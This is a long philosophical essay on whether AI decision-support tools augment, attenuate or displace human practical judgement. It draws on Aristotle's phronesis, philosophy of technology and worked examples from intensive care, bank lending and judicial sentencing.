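# Whether AI Decision-Support Systems Displace or Augment Human Practical Judgement

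## Practical judgement and decision-support systems

Practical judgement is the ability, gained through practice, to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well what to do about it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle called it *phronesis*, usually translated as "practical wisdom". Doctors, judges, teachers and managers all rely on it, and so does anyone deciding how to break bad news to a friend. Software now informs many decisions that call for such judgement. Courts consult risk scores, hospitals run programs that flag patients who may deteriorate, and people ask language models such as ChatGPT for advice on their jobs and families. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether these systems replace practical judgement, weaken it or extend it.

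Doctors on a children's intensive care ward may use a program to predict which patients will need critical care. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes how such a program can fail. One patient is getting worse and another is recovering, and at some moment their measurements are the same. The program therefore returns the same prediction for both, although the recovering patient is ready to go home and the other will soon be in danger.

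A doctor who has watched both children since the morning may know whether each is improving or getting worse. If she overrides the prediction for one of them, she has clearly used her own judgement. If she accepts it for both, she may have weighed it against what she saw or simply deferred to it, and the medical record would look the same either way. Better software would fix this error, and Sokol and colleagues recommend models that follow a patient over time. But it would still be unclear how much of the judging a person does when she formally makes the decision and a system supplies the recommendation, and whether she becomes better or worse at it.

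### Aristotle's account of phronesis

Book VI of the *Ethics* lists five states of mind through which people reach truth, and Aristotle explains phronesis largely by contrasting it with scientific knowledge and craft.

Scientific knowledge (*episteme*) deals with what cannot be otherwise. A geometer can prove a theorem that holds for all triangles, and a teacher can pass the proof on. Nobody deliberates about such things, since deliberating would change nothing. Phronesis deals with what a person could do or leave undone, so it cannot consist of proofs.

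Craft (*techne*) also deals with things that could be otherwise, but it aims at a product. A builder works for the sake of the house, whereas good action is its own end. Aristotle notes that a craftsman who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, because he at least has the skill, but someone who acts badly on purpose is worse than someone who does so by mistake. Phronesis therefore belongs with the virtues, as a true and reasoned capacity to act in matters of human good.

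Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. A person who knows that light meats are wholesome, but doesn't know which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Aristotle uses the same point to explain why there are brilliant young mathematicians but, in his view, no young people with practical wisdom. Mathematics works by abstraction, while particulars become familiar only through experience, which takes time.

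The last step in a practical decision is to recognise that a particular situation fits a general description. This recognition does not come from further argument. Aristotle calls it a kind of perception, like seeing that a figure is a triangle. Deliberation can go wrong at this step even when the general knowledge is sound. For example, a doctor may know that a deteriorating child needs treatment early but fail to see that this child is deteriorating.

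Aristotle says in Book II that particular cases fall under no art or precept, and that agents must consider for themselves what suits the occasion, as in medicine or navigation. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, it does not follow that the trainer should order six, which may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* reads this as a denial that any set of rules, however complicated, could solve every practical problem. The entry also cautions against exaggerating this view. Aristotle holds that some acts, such as murder and theft, are always wrong, and the wise person's "seeing" is more than a hunch, because deliberation is a form of rational inquiry whose conclusions are supported by reasons.

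Aristotle distinguishes phronesis, or practical wisdom, from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. A bad person can be very clever, but phronesis also requires a good goal, and Aristotle thinks that bad character prevents people from seeing what the good goal is. Pleasure and pain distort beliefs about what to do, though not beliefs about triangles. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, or good in the full sense without being practically wise.

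### Habituation, and acting on someone else's suggestion

Aristotle held that people form character and judgement through habituation, that is, by repeatedly acting and judging in real situations. He says people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Practice can also do harm, since playing the lyre badly produces bad lyre players.

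It is less clear whether habituation alone produces phronesis. Book II opens by assigning virtues of character to habit and intellectual virtues mainly to teaching, which needs experience and time, and Aristotle classes phronesis as an intellectual virtue. According to Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, John McDowell and others treat the result of habituation as already a primitive form of phronesis, while Terence Irwin keeps the two further apart. Jimenez argues that habit and experience (*empeiria*) contribute different things. Good habits give people a grasp of which ends are worth pursuing, and experience lets them recognise those ends in concrete circumstances and find ways to reach them. Her best evidence is Aristotle's comparison of professional soldiers, who have the experience without the good habits, with citizen soldiers, who have the habits without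 the experience. Most recent commentators agree that habituation is more than drill and changes how the learner sees situations. On any of these readings, a person needs a long run of real cases to develop phronesis.

Doing the right thing is not yet acting virtuously. For that, Aristotle sets three conditions on the agent:

1. The agent knows what he or she is doing.
2. The agent chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
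3. The act comes from a firm and stable character.

Aristotle introduces his conditions for virtuous action with an example that also applies to a doctor using a decision-support system. A person can write something grammatical by chance, or "at the suggestion of another", without being a grammarian. A grammarian must write it from his own knowledge of grammar. By this standard, a correct decision is weak evidence that the person who made it has good judgement.

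Aristotle applies the full set of conditions on the agent only to the virtues, not to the crafts, whose products have their goodness in themselves. Medicine is one of his usual examples of a craft. If choosing an antibiotic for a child is pure craft, whether the child gets the right drug matters much more than where the idea came from. But if the choice also involves deciding how much risk a family should bear, or when to stop treating, the full set of conditions applies. Most professional decisions probably involve both, and people who disagree about decision support are often thinking of different parts of the decision.

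Near the end of Book VI, Aristotle raises an objection to his own view that is even closer to the modern question. People who want to be healthy do not all study medicine; they ask a doctor. They could likewise obey someone wise instead of acquiring wisdom themselves. Aristotle replies partly that phronesis is worth having for itself, as the excellence of a part of the mind, and partly that doing what a just person would do differs from doing it as a just person does, from choice and for the sake of the act. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a close reading of this chapter, takes the reply to show that phronesis has an executive side. The wise person carries out the decision in a way that expresses her own knowledge of why the act is fine, and an adviser can't supply that along with the instruction.

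The same chapter has started a long dispute over whether phronesis sets ends or only finds means. Aristotle writes there that virtue makes the goal right and phronesis makes right the things that lead to it. Jessica Moss, in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011), reads this literally, arguing that character, formed by non-rational habituation, supplies the goals and practical intellect works out how to pursue them. She uses "means" broadly, to include working out what would count as generous or just in the circumstances. Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, replies that the sentence is part of an argument about someone Aristotle assumes is already good, and that Aristotle then denies that anyone can be fully good without phronesis. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* adds that if phronesis only found means, the objection about obedience would remain unanswered,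 because one can get means from other people.

The dispute over phronesis, or practical wisdom, affects how much human judgement a decision-support system could replace. If phronesis is only the ability to find means to a goal that is already specified, a system that reliably finds good means can do much of the same job. If phronesis also includes working out what the goal amounts to in a particular case, a system built to pursue a fixed target leaves that task to someone else, perhaps whoever chose the target.

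### Wisdom as a skill

Contemporary philosophers have tried to state what practical wisdom requires without taking on all of Aristotle's psychology. Stephen Grimm's account has three conditions. A wise person:

1. knows what is good or important for well-being;
2. knows where he or she stands in relation to it;
3. knows a strategy for obtaining it.

A person can meet one of the conditions without meeting the others. For example, someone may know that friendship matters but not notice that his own friendships have lapsed, and so never look for a remedy.

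Grimm's conditions all concern knowledge. Other philosophers go further and class wisdom as a skill, so that a wise person must also reliably succeed at living well and understand why they succeed. Psychological research on skills is then relevant. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein name two preconditions for developing a skill: an environment regular enough to learn from, and an adequate opportunity to learn. A technology that changed either of these could change how much wisdom people acquire.

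The skill view departs from Aristotle in places. He denies that phronesis is a craft, and he says that people cannot forget it, which seems to conflict with the idea that it fades without use. He may mean only that people do not lose it the way they forget a memorised fact, since he says in Book II that the same kinds of activity that produce a virtue can destroy it.

### Decision support and the stages of a decision

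A decision-support system is software that informs, scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally keeps the decision. In full automation, the system selects an action and carries it out without a person. Many arrangements fall between the two. A scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels, running from a computer that offers no help, through one that suggests a single option and one that acts if the person approves, to one that acts without consulting anybody. Decision support covers the levels at which nothing happens until a person approves.

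Under that definition, a person can formally hold full authority over a decision while contributing very little to it. Sokol and colleagues call "decision support" a misnomer for most medical AI, because these tools present doctors with ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. Their criticism is about how developers build the tools, and it is compatible with the definition.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A single scale of authority misses these differences. The paper starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of it, and its criteria for judging a design include mental workload, awareness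 of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

A fifth stage, learning from the outcome, is worth adding for practical judgement, because the four-stage model describes one decision, while habituation concerns what a person carries from one decision to the next. The table maps three common kinds of system to the five stages. Products vary considerably, so the entries describe typical cases.

| Stage | Risk score | Clinical support tool | Language-model adviser |
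| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Takes a fixed list of recorded facts | Reads test results and measurements from the patient's record | Relies mostly on the user's own description; may ask questions or search |
| Analysing it | Turns the facts into one number or category | Estimates a diagnosis or likely course, sometimes with an explanation | Interprets the situation in words and picks out considerations |
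| Selecting a decision | The person decides, though a cut-off may point to one answer | Often recommends a test or treatment; the doctor decides | Lists options or recommends one, depending on the request |
| Acting on it | The person acts | The doctor acts, sometimes by approving an order that the tool has filled in | The user acts, often with text that the system drafted |
| Learning from the outcome | The person learns if news of the outcome arrives; developers may refit the score | The doctor learns from follow-up; developers may retrain the tool | The user learns; the outcome seldom reaches the system |

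The adviser's column applies only while the system just gives advice. If a company connects the same language model to its email and payment systems and lets it act unprompted, the system is fully automated.

In all three columns the person keeps the formal choice, so the more telling differences are in how information is gathered and analysed. For Aristotle, practical judgement depends largely on perceiving the particulars, which happens mainly at those stages. A risk score fixes in advance which facts count. In the case of the two patients, the program lost the vital fact, the direction in which each was heading, before anyone made a choice. With a language-model adviser, the user chooses what to describe, but a user who has missed something important will usually leave it out of the question too.

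Learning from the outcome is difficult with or without a decision-support system. A doctor who gives antibiotics early may never find out whether the child needed them. Childhood sepsis adds a further difficulty because its current definition requires a confirmed or suspected infection. Sokol and colleagues explain that, in practice, "suspected" means a physician ordered a microbiological test. Doctors are known to order too many of these tests. A program trained on the resulting records therefore learns in part from what earlier doctors suspected, and its predictions may repeat those doctors' mistakes.

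## How a tool can augment, attenuate or displace judgement

People usually make practical decisions with tools such as maps, account books, thermometers and lists, and some philosophers think these tools shape judgement as well as aid it. Andrew Zelny, who began doctoral research at the University of Edinburgh in 2022, argues that phronesis, or practical wisdom, is technologically mediated, and that this mediation can augment, diminish or displace it. He thinks the rapid spread of new AI threatens to diminish phronesis, but he doesn't treat decline as inevitable. In his project at the Centre for Technomoral Futures, *Technologically Mediated Phronesis and the Necessity for Mindful Design*, he also aims to defend a moral duty to design technologies that promote phronesis.

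Sorting real decision-support systems into these relations requires fairly precise definitions. The working definitions below are not Zelny's own, and "attenuating" replaces his word "diminishing".

- **Augmenting:** the person judges more widely or more finely than she would without the tool.
- **Attenuating:** the person still judges, but she sees less, weighs less or deliberates less.
- **Displacing:** the system's output takes the place of her judgement.

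### Borgmann's devices and focal things

Zelny arrives at the three relations by adapting the work of Albert Borgmann, a German-born American philosopher of technology. Borgmann's best-known example is heating. A family with a hearth has to gather and chop wood and keep the fire going, while a family with central heating only has to turn a thermostat. Borgmann calls the heating system a device, because it delivers a commodity (warmth) through machinery that the user neither sees nor needs to understand. He calls the hearth a focal thing, because it demands skill and attention and gives the household something to gather around. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he worried that devices were crowding out focal things and weakening people's engagement with the world.

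Borgmann distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as cooking for friends, and he welcomed most of the technology that removed the bad ones.

Borgmann later extended the contrast to simulated experience. Suppose a jogger is thinking of moving for a job, and the employer offers her a perfect simulator of the mountain trail she would leave behind. Borgmann thinks the simulated run would differ from the real one even if it felt the same, because she could start or stop it whenever she liked and it would have no connection with the rest of her day. He calls such a reality disposable. The mountain has a commanding presence, since she has to drive there, unpack her gear and put up with the weather. Zelny fears that new AI will favour disposable realities over commanding ones.

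A risk score has most of the features of a device. The verdict is the commodity, and the user can obtain it with little skill and without seeing the machinery that produces it. The record behind the score is also disposable, because a loan officer can open a file, close it and go on to the next. But an applicant sitting across the desk can interrupt her or burst into tears. Perceiving the particulars, as Aristotle describes it, seems to need some contact such as this face-to-face meeting, in which the facts can surprise the person judging.

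Borgmann also contrasts a musical score with a compact disc. Only someone who can read music can use the score, while anybody can play the disc. Clinical guidelines resemble the score, because a doctor still has to work out what they mean for the child she is treating, whereas a finished recommendation is more like the disc.

### Ihde and Verbeek on mediation

In *Devices of Engagement*, Verbeek (2002) objects that Borgmann sees mainly the losses. Someone listening to a CD can be deeply engaged with Bach and compare several performances without finding a pianist. Electronic pianos let students who move often and share houses keep playing. Microwave ovens even made extra work for some cooks, who started preparing a separate portion for each person.

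Verbeek traces the problem to Borgmann's use of "engagement" for both exertion, like chopping wood, and absorption in something worth doing for its own sake, like playing the piano. Devices mostly remove exertion, such as drawing water from a well, which few people ever did for its own sake. But exertion and judgement are harder to separate in a loan officer's work than in heating a house. The distinction suggests that software that copies figures from payslips takes nothing from her judgement, yet an officer who types in the figures herself may notice that one month looks odd. It is difficult to know in advance how much of her perceiving happens during such drudgery.

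Verbeek proposes replacing Borgmann's general diagnosis with an idea from the American philosopher Don Ihde, that every tool amplifies some ways of experiencing the world and reduces others. Email, for example, removes tone of voice and facial expression but lets people word their replies carefully. Ihde, Verbeek and Zelny all work from the perspective of postphenomenology, a school that studies how technologies shape the relation between people and their world.

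Every tool fits this structure, so the structure alone can't show whether a tool is good for judgement. An evaluator still has to find out what the tool reduces and whether the decision depended on it. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025), for example, criticises AI scribes, which record and summarise medical consultations, for favouring what doctors can measure and put into words over what is tacit and relational. That would be attenuation, since the doctor still judges but with less in view. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raises the broader concern that AI frames health as a problem of information and reduces patients to data points.

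Both arguments are conceptual, and neither rests on measurements of what doctors notice. A doctor who no longer has to type during the consultation might look at her patient more and so notice more, which is the opposite of what the scribe's critics expect.

### Krakauer's abacus and calculator

Ihde's structure describes a person using a tool, while David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, was interested in what the person can do once the tool is gone. His essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), is about cognitive artifacts, which *Cognitive Artifacts* (Giardino, 2025) defines as artificial devices designed to aid a mental process. Expert abacus users can calculate without the abacus by using a mental model of it, and Krakauer calls such tools complementary. He calls calculators, satellite navigation and machine-learning systems competitive, because people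 do better with them but without them are "no better than when we started".

The philosopher John Danaher, in a reply on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), found this distinction useful but loose, and defined it more precisely. In his version, a complementary artifact improves performance, and a user who has mastered it can reach a similar level with a mental equivalent. A competitive artifact improves performance only while the user has it, and afterwards the user is no better than before and "possibly worse". This definition covers people who have lost something as well as those who have gained nothing lasting, whom Krakauer's phrase already fits.

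Danaher suspects that the categories form a spectrum, and he gives an example that fits neither well. He thinks much better with a notepad and pen than without them. They don't do his thinking for him, but he can't replace them with a mental image, as an expert abacus user can replace the abacus. He calls tools like the notepad and pen "truly complementary", whereas he compares the abacus to training wheels on a bicycle.

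On performance alone, though, the notepad is hard to tell from a calculator, because a user who loses either may simply perform as he did before he had it. They differ in who does the thinking while the tool is in use, which test scores don't measure. A decision-support system therefore needs two separate assessments, one of who makes the judgement in the decision at hand and one of how the person's own capacity to judge changes over time.

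The second assessment has a complication of its own, which Danaher takes from the designer Donald Norman: tools change the task. A woman with a to-do list no longer searches her memory. She writes the list, keeps it somewhere and remembers to look at it. Losing the older skill may be a fair price for time to do something better. Socrates warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will produce forgetfulness, and hardly anyone now regrets writing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) treats this record as a reason to be cautious about new alarms. It adds, however, that AI agents are the first tools to substitute for the inferential step itself, where earlier ones stored or transmitted the results. (A calculator arguably did that for arithmetic, though not for deciding what to do.)

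Losing the skill to do a task unaided counts against a tool only if the skill is still worth having. In decision support it usually is, because somebody has to notice when the tool's recommendation is wrong.

### Where attenuation ends and displacement begins

Attenuation and displacement differ, but they can look alike to an observer because in both cases a person signs a decision she might not have reached alone.

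| | Attenuating | Displacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the judgement? | The person, with fewer facts or less thought | Nobody at the point of decision; the system's output settles the matter, even if a person confirms it |
| Does the person notice the change? | Often not, because she has reasons of her own and the screen shows no gap where the missing facts would be | She can, if she tries to give a reason other than the recommendation; in routine approval she may never try |
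| Who answers for the result? | The person, along with whoever narrowed what she saw | On paper, often the person; in substance, mainly those who built the system, set its cut-off and chose to rely on it |
| What would restore the judgement? | The missing facts, options or time | Sight of the case, a view of her own and the power to act on it; practice as well, if her skill has faded |

One test of whether a tool has displaced a person's judgement is to keep its recommendation the same, change the facts she can see, and see whether her decision changes. The two children in intensive care come close to a natural version of this test, because the program returned the same prediction for both. A doctor who treats one such pair alike may still have judged each case, but if she treats every such pair alike for a month, the program has probably displaced her judgement.

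The reverse test, in which an observer changes the recommendation but keeps the facts the same, is less informative because a person who rightly trusts a good tool will often change her mind too.

Tools usually displace judgement through deference, in which a person adopts a system's verdict in place of her own reasons. She could instead heed the system, forming her own judgement and then weighing the system's verdict and reasons against it. Deference can be deliberate. For example, a doctor might study a program's record and decide to follow it for a certain class of dosing decisions. She has then judged the program, and judged it well if the record is good, but she no longer judges each dose. This arrangement may be entirely sensible, even though it displaces her judgement, because displacement concerns only who does the judging.

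Some writers use "displace" more loosely. *From Phronesis to Pronoia* (2026) argues that algorithmically mediated communication displaces practical wisdom because it creates a norm of deliberating in advance about how others will receive one's actions. People who follow this norm are still deliberating, so under the definitions above their judgement is attenuated rather than displaced, unless something else makes the decision for them.

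### How a person who formally decides can still be displaced

Hirmiz (2024) argues in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* that technology substitutes for a person when it permanently takes over her authority, duties and responsibility in a role, and assists her when she delegates tasks to it but keeps the greater authority. On this account, a doctor who disagrees with a decision-support system but then defers to it is still using assistive technology, because she made the decision to defer.

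That approach suits Hirmiz's question of what kinds of AI hospitals should introduce, but it will miss many cases of displaced judgement. A person can exercise authority, the power to settle a matter, by clicking "approve" two hundred times a day. The hospital has given her the power to disagree, but she may lack the time, the facts or the inclination to work out whether she disagrees. She is like Aristotle's man who writes something grammatical at another's suggestion.

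A hard case from Hirmiz shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A hypothetical hospital gives an anaesthetist several separate machines, each of which only assists her, although together they do her job. One interviews patients and another plans the anaesthetic. Others watch vital signs during surgery, give drugs when blood pressure drops and prescribe medication afterwards.

Tools can also take over a single decision one stage at a time. A bank might buy one product that gathers the facts about an applicant, a second that scores them and a third that drafts the letter. Each purchase leaves the loan officer in charge of the remaining stages, but after the third she only has to sign.

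### Performance with the tool, and without it afterwards

Three measurements keep the decision at hand separate from the person's capacity over time:

- **H0** is how well she decides unaided, before she starts using the tool.
- **A** is how well she decides with it.
- **H1** is how well she decides unaided, after a period of use.

All three need comparable cases and the same scoring. The benefit of the tool is then A − H0, and the change in the person is H1 − H0. If the tool fails one morning, performance drops by A − H1, which works out as the benefit plus whatever she has lost:

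A − H1 = (A − H0) + (H0 − H1)

The drop can therefore widen because the tool got better or because she got worse, and only someone with all three numbers can tell which.

Krakauer's calculator user performs better with the tool (A) than they did unaided before using it (H0), but their unaided performance afterwards (H1) is the same as before. For a successful abacus user, H1 rises most of the way to A. The worrying pattern is when A is above H0 but H1 is below H0. This could arise because the tool raises performance while it is in use but does nothing for unaided performance.

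Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person follows the tool in 80% of cases and decides the rest herself. The tool is right 90% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, and the cases she keeps are no harder than the others. Then H0 is 75 and

A = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87.

If her own accuracy falls to 65, so that H1 is 65, then

A = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 65 = 85.

She has lost ten points of skill, but her aided performance has dropped by only two, which her manager might well attribute to chance. If she followed the tool every time, A would stay at 90 no matter how bad she became. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) calls this kind of trade the "efficiency-atrophy paradox". The arithmetic shows only that it is possible. We need experiments that measure people's unaided performance to find out how often it happens.

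Comparing H1 with H0 can also make a tool look better than it is, especially for beginners. A trainee who would have improved from 50 to 70 in a year of unaided practice might reach only 60 with the tool. Her H1 would still be higher than her H0, even though the tool had slowed her improvement. To detect this, researchers need a comparison group that does the same work for the same year without the tool.

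### A loan officer and three systems

A roofer applies to a bank for a loan to buy a van. The bank's records show three months of low income and one missed payment. The low months were December to February, when he gets little work, and he missed the payment in the week he changed banks. The bank's scoring model does not account for either explanation.

Under *automatic decline*, software rejects every application below a cut-off score and sends the letter. This fully automates those decisions, although the bank's rules still name the loan officer as the decision-maker and she is named at the bottom of the letter. The software has displaced her judgement. She never sees the roofer's file, and may learn of his case only if he rings to complain.

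Suppose the officer opens the file and sees the tool's verdict, "Decline: high risk", at the top. She has four minutes. She reads on with the verdict in mind, finds the missed payment and agrees. She has made a judgement she could defend, and a large deposit would have changed her mind. But her judgement is attenuated, because she didn't wonder why the applicant's income dipped in winter.

The officer reads the roofer's file and types "probably decline, unstable income" before the software displays anything. The software then lists facts her note leaves out, including the months of low income and the date of the missed payment, and shows how loans to earlier borrowers in seasonal trades turned out. She rings the roofer, then approves a smaller loan with higher repayments in summer. The tool has augmented her judgement, because she saw more than she would have alone and came up with the arrangement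 herself.

Suppose that three equally able officers each work with one of these systems for a year. The bank then tests them on 100 old applications for loans it made, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. **The scores below are invented.** They give the number of sound decisions out of 100, and A counts whatever decision goes out under the officer's name.

| System | H0 | A | H1 | A − H0 | H1 − H0 |
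| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic decline | 70 | 82 | 61 | +12 | −9 |
| Verdict first, four minutes | 70 | 80 | 66 | +10 | −4 |
| Officer's view first | 70 | 81 | 77 | +11 | +7 |

A manager who looked only at A would see three almost equal systems and would probably choose automatic decline, which is also likely to be the cheapest to run. If the software then went down for a week, performance would fall by 21 points under automatic decline, 14 under verdict first and 4 under officer's view first.

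The remedies would differ as well. The officer who sees the verdict first mostly needs more time and a clearer display of the dates. Adding the dates to the roofer's file would not help the officer whose software declines automatically, because she never opens the file. The bank would have to return the applications to her, and because her unaided score was 61, she would need some practice before the bank relied on her.

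Whether a tool augments, attenuates or displaces judgement doesn't by itself determine what happens to H1. An officer whose judgement is displaced for a fortnight would probably lose nothing measurable. She might even improve if the bank let her spend the freed hours on difficult applications. Someone else could work for years with a tool that augments their judgement and be no better without it, as with Danaher and his notepad.

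Loan officers also have to judge more than whether a borrower will repay. An officer may have to decide whether to press a man for a missed payment in the month his wife died. That isn't a forecasting problem, and a test based on repayment records wouldn't measure how well the officer handled it.

### One tool, several relations

*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations*, which also builds on Borgmann, classifies people's relations to tools rather than the tools themselves. The same car can be an instrument to a mechanic who restores old cars and knows what every part does, and a device to most drivers. Loan software can also be either, depending on how people use it. An officer with twenty years' experience might cover the verdict with a sticky note until she has read the file, which makes the verdict-first system work much like the view-first one. A colleague using the view-first system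 might type "ok" in the box to get to the next screen, and then accept whatever the old cases suggest.

"Augmenting" describes a particular person's use of a tool, for a particular judgement and under particular conditions, rather than the software itself. The same software can therefore augment one officer's judgement and displace another's. It can also do both for one officer: a program that works out monthly affordability can displace her arithmetic while augmenting her judgement about the roofer. Hirmiz likewise treats substitution as relative to a role. Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, finds a similar split within mathematics, where computation can extend the creative use of expertise while certain approaches involving AI displace it.

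But the design sets many of the limits on the user's freedom. An officer cannot judge a file she never receives, however careful she is, so automatic decline leaves her no choice about how she relates to the tool. With the verdict-first screen she can still use the sticky note, though a four-minute limit makes that harder. Similarly, *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* grants that a parent and child could use a language model to invent a bedtime story together, but says the technology tends to encourage them to sit back and consume one.

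To describe a design fairly, we therefore have to say how many officers, working at their normal pace, end up in each relation. Researchers can test this by giving comparable groups different interfaces, but they would have to account for each officer's history. The woman with the sticky note learned to read files before the software arrived, whereas a recruit who has only ever worked with the verdict at the top of the screen never formed that habit. The recruit's H0, if anyone had measured it, would be the score of someone who had never judged an application.

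## The argument that AI removes the practice judgement depends on

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, writing for a 2021 symposium on ethics and AI, argue that software is taking over so many ordinary decisions that people will lose the practice that practical judgement depends on. They think nearly everyone is becoming like the bank recruit who never judged an application alone. They mainly have in mind statistical machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to classify new ones.

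Most critics of these programs object to their bias and their errors. Eisikovits and Feldman take both seriously but think developers can correct them. When the public learned that face-recognition software worked best on white men, for example, companies added more pictures of other people to the training data and the software improved. Eisikovits and Feldman even expect that automated decisions about sentencing, policing and hiring could become fairer than human ones. They ask whether there would still be reason to worry if that happened.

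### The argument step by step

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People flourish by exercising their reason well, and practical judgement is a large part of this.
2. People acquire practical judgement, and keep it, by weighing the particulars of one case after another.
3. Many of these cases come up at work, where people decide whom to hire, whether to lend and how severely to punish.
4. AI is taking over such decisions.
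5. Most people will not find enough other occasions for judging to make up for the ones they lose.
6. So people's capacity for practical judgement will decline.
7. So people will flourish less, even if the decisions themselves get better.

The claim about flourishing comes from Aristotle's function argument, in Book I of the *Ethics*. People do most things for the sake of something else, such as going to the dentist to keep their teeth healthy. Aristotle thinks there must be something they want purely for itself, since otherwise all desire would be empty, and he agrees with common opinion that this highest good is happiness (*eudaimonia*, also translated as "flourishing"). To work out what happiness consists in, he considers function. A good flute player is one who plays the flute well, so if human beings also have a function, living well will mean performing it well. Humans share growth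 with plants and perception with animals, so the distinctively human activity is reason. Aristotle concludes that happiness is "activity of the rational part of the soul on the basis of virtue" (translated in Baker, 2015, *The Concept of Ergon*) in a complete life.

Eisikovits and Feldman illustrate the role of habit with a phone call from a police charity asking for money for officers' orphans. To respond well, a person has to judge quickly whether the caller is reliable, what she still has to pay this month, how much she has already given away and how this cause compares with others. Someone who keeps getting this right becomes generous. Software that set the amount for her would save her the effort, but it would also take away the practice.

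They leave open whether such software really judges, although they think a model can imitate the way a wise person weighs particulars. Their argument requires only that the software replace the person who used to do the weighing.

The argument involves two losses that are easy to confuse. A judge who no longer judges loses the exercise of an ability, which is bad for her according to Aristotle's function argument, even if the ability itself stays intact. After years without practice she may also lose the ability, a loss that habituation explains.

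### Judge Forer's resignation

Eisikovits and Feldman's main example is Lois Forer, a Philadelphia judge who left the bench over the sentence in one case. In *Justice by the numbers*, Forer describes the defendant, Michael, as a 24-year-old with a wife and a small daughter. After losing his job, he got drunk and held up a taxi with a toy gun, taking $50 and hurting nobody. It was his first offence.

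Pennsylvania law set a mandatory minimum of five years for robbery on public transportation, including taxis, if the prosecutor asked for it, as this one did. The law did not let the judge consider Michael's record or state of mind. Forer held it unconstitutional, as she had in earlier cases, and turned to the state's sentencing guidelines, which gave a minimum of 24 months. Judges could depart from the guidelines if they explained why in writing. In 1984 she sentenced Michael to eleven and a half months in the county jail, let him out during the day to work, and added two years' probation and repayment of the $50. He served the sentence, repaid the money and found steady work. In 1986 the state supreme court ordered her to resentence him to at least five years.

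Eisikovits and Feldman took the story from a book by Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe, and they present it as a conflict with sentencing guidelines. In Forer's account, she could depart from the guidelines but not from the mandatory minimum. They also write that she dutifully imposed the longer sentence and then resigned, which is hard to reconcile with her remark that she had not seen Michael since 1984. According to Publishers Weekly's review of her later book, *A Rage to Punish*, she left in 1988 when ordered to resentence him.

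The difference between the guidelines and the statute matters because Eisikovits and Feldman say that sentencing guidelines, though not machine learning, are close enough to it to serve as an analogy.

| | Facts it uses | Where the weights come from | What the judge can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory minimum | The offence and where it happened | The legislature | Nothing, once the prosecutor invokes it, unless the law is unconstitutional |
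| Pennsylvania's guidelines | A limited list of factors | The state | Depart from it, with written reasons |
| Learned model | Whatever facts the developers supply, often a great many | Patterns in past cases | Depends on the law and the court's rules |

All three give the same answer for the same recorded facts and settle how much each fact counts before the judge meets the defendant. A learned model could be the least crude of them. Forer complained that the guidelines left out whether an offender was looking after small children or was emotionally distraught, and developers could add both facts to a model if somebody recorded them. But anyone can read a statute and argue against it, as Forer did, whereas it is often impossible to say why a neural network put a case in one category rather than another.

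The analogy is weakest on the legal order to comply, which drove Forer out. According to *A Judge’s Attempt at Sentencing Consistency After Booker*, federal guidelines largely curtailed judges' discretion from 1987 to 2005. The Supreme Court then made them advisory, and judges followed them in only about half of cases. The same kind of guidelines could therefore displace a judge's judgement when they were binding and merely inform it once they were advisory. Mandatory minimums remained, and Gleeson, a Brooklyn judge, told Michigan Public (2014) that they "take judging out of the mix", sometimes entirely. So Forer's case resembles automatic decline at the bank much more than a risk score that a judge may ignore.

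Forer's case is also better evidence that people can lose the chance to use their judgement than that they can lose the ability. Nothing suggests that her judgement had faded when she left, but she could no longer use it where it mattered to her. Eisikovits and Feldman say that judging had become "demoralized", meaning both that the work had lost its moral content and that the judge had lost heart.

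But much of the story's force comes from its outcome. Five years for a $50 robbery with a toy gun seems plainly unjust, while Eisikovits and Feldman's thesis is about decisions at least as fair as human ones. A proper test of that thesis would replace the statute with a model that recommended Forer's own sentence for Michael and restrained harsher judges in other courtrooms. Forer might still have disliked signing its recommendations, but her resignation would look much less admirable.

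Discretion also remained in Michael's case. The prosecutor could have chosen not to demand the five years, and one of Forer's constitutional objections was that this moved power from the judge to the prosecutor. In automated lending, too, somebody has to choose the cut-off score. But only a few people make such choices, and they rarely see an applicant, so they get little practice in perceiving particulars.

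### Doing without the function argument

Eisikovits and Feldman admit that the function argument is open to doubt. There may be no highest good. Carpenters and eyes have functions, but it doesn't follow that human beings as such have one. The early utilitarians and Freud explained happiness through pleasure or the satisfaction of desire rather than function.

Aristotle's own text raises another difficulty. His definition adds that, if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with the best of them, and in Book X he ranks contemplation above the life of practical virtue. He might not have objected to a machine that took over administration and left people free to do philosophy.

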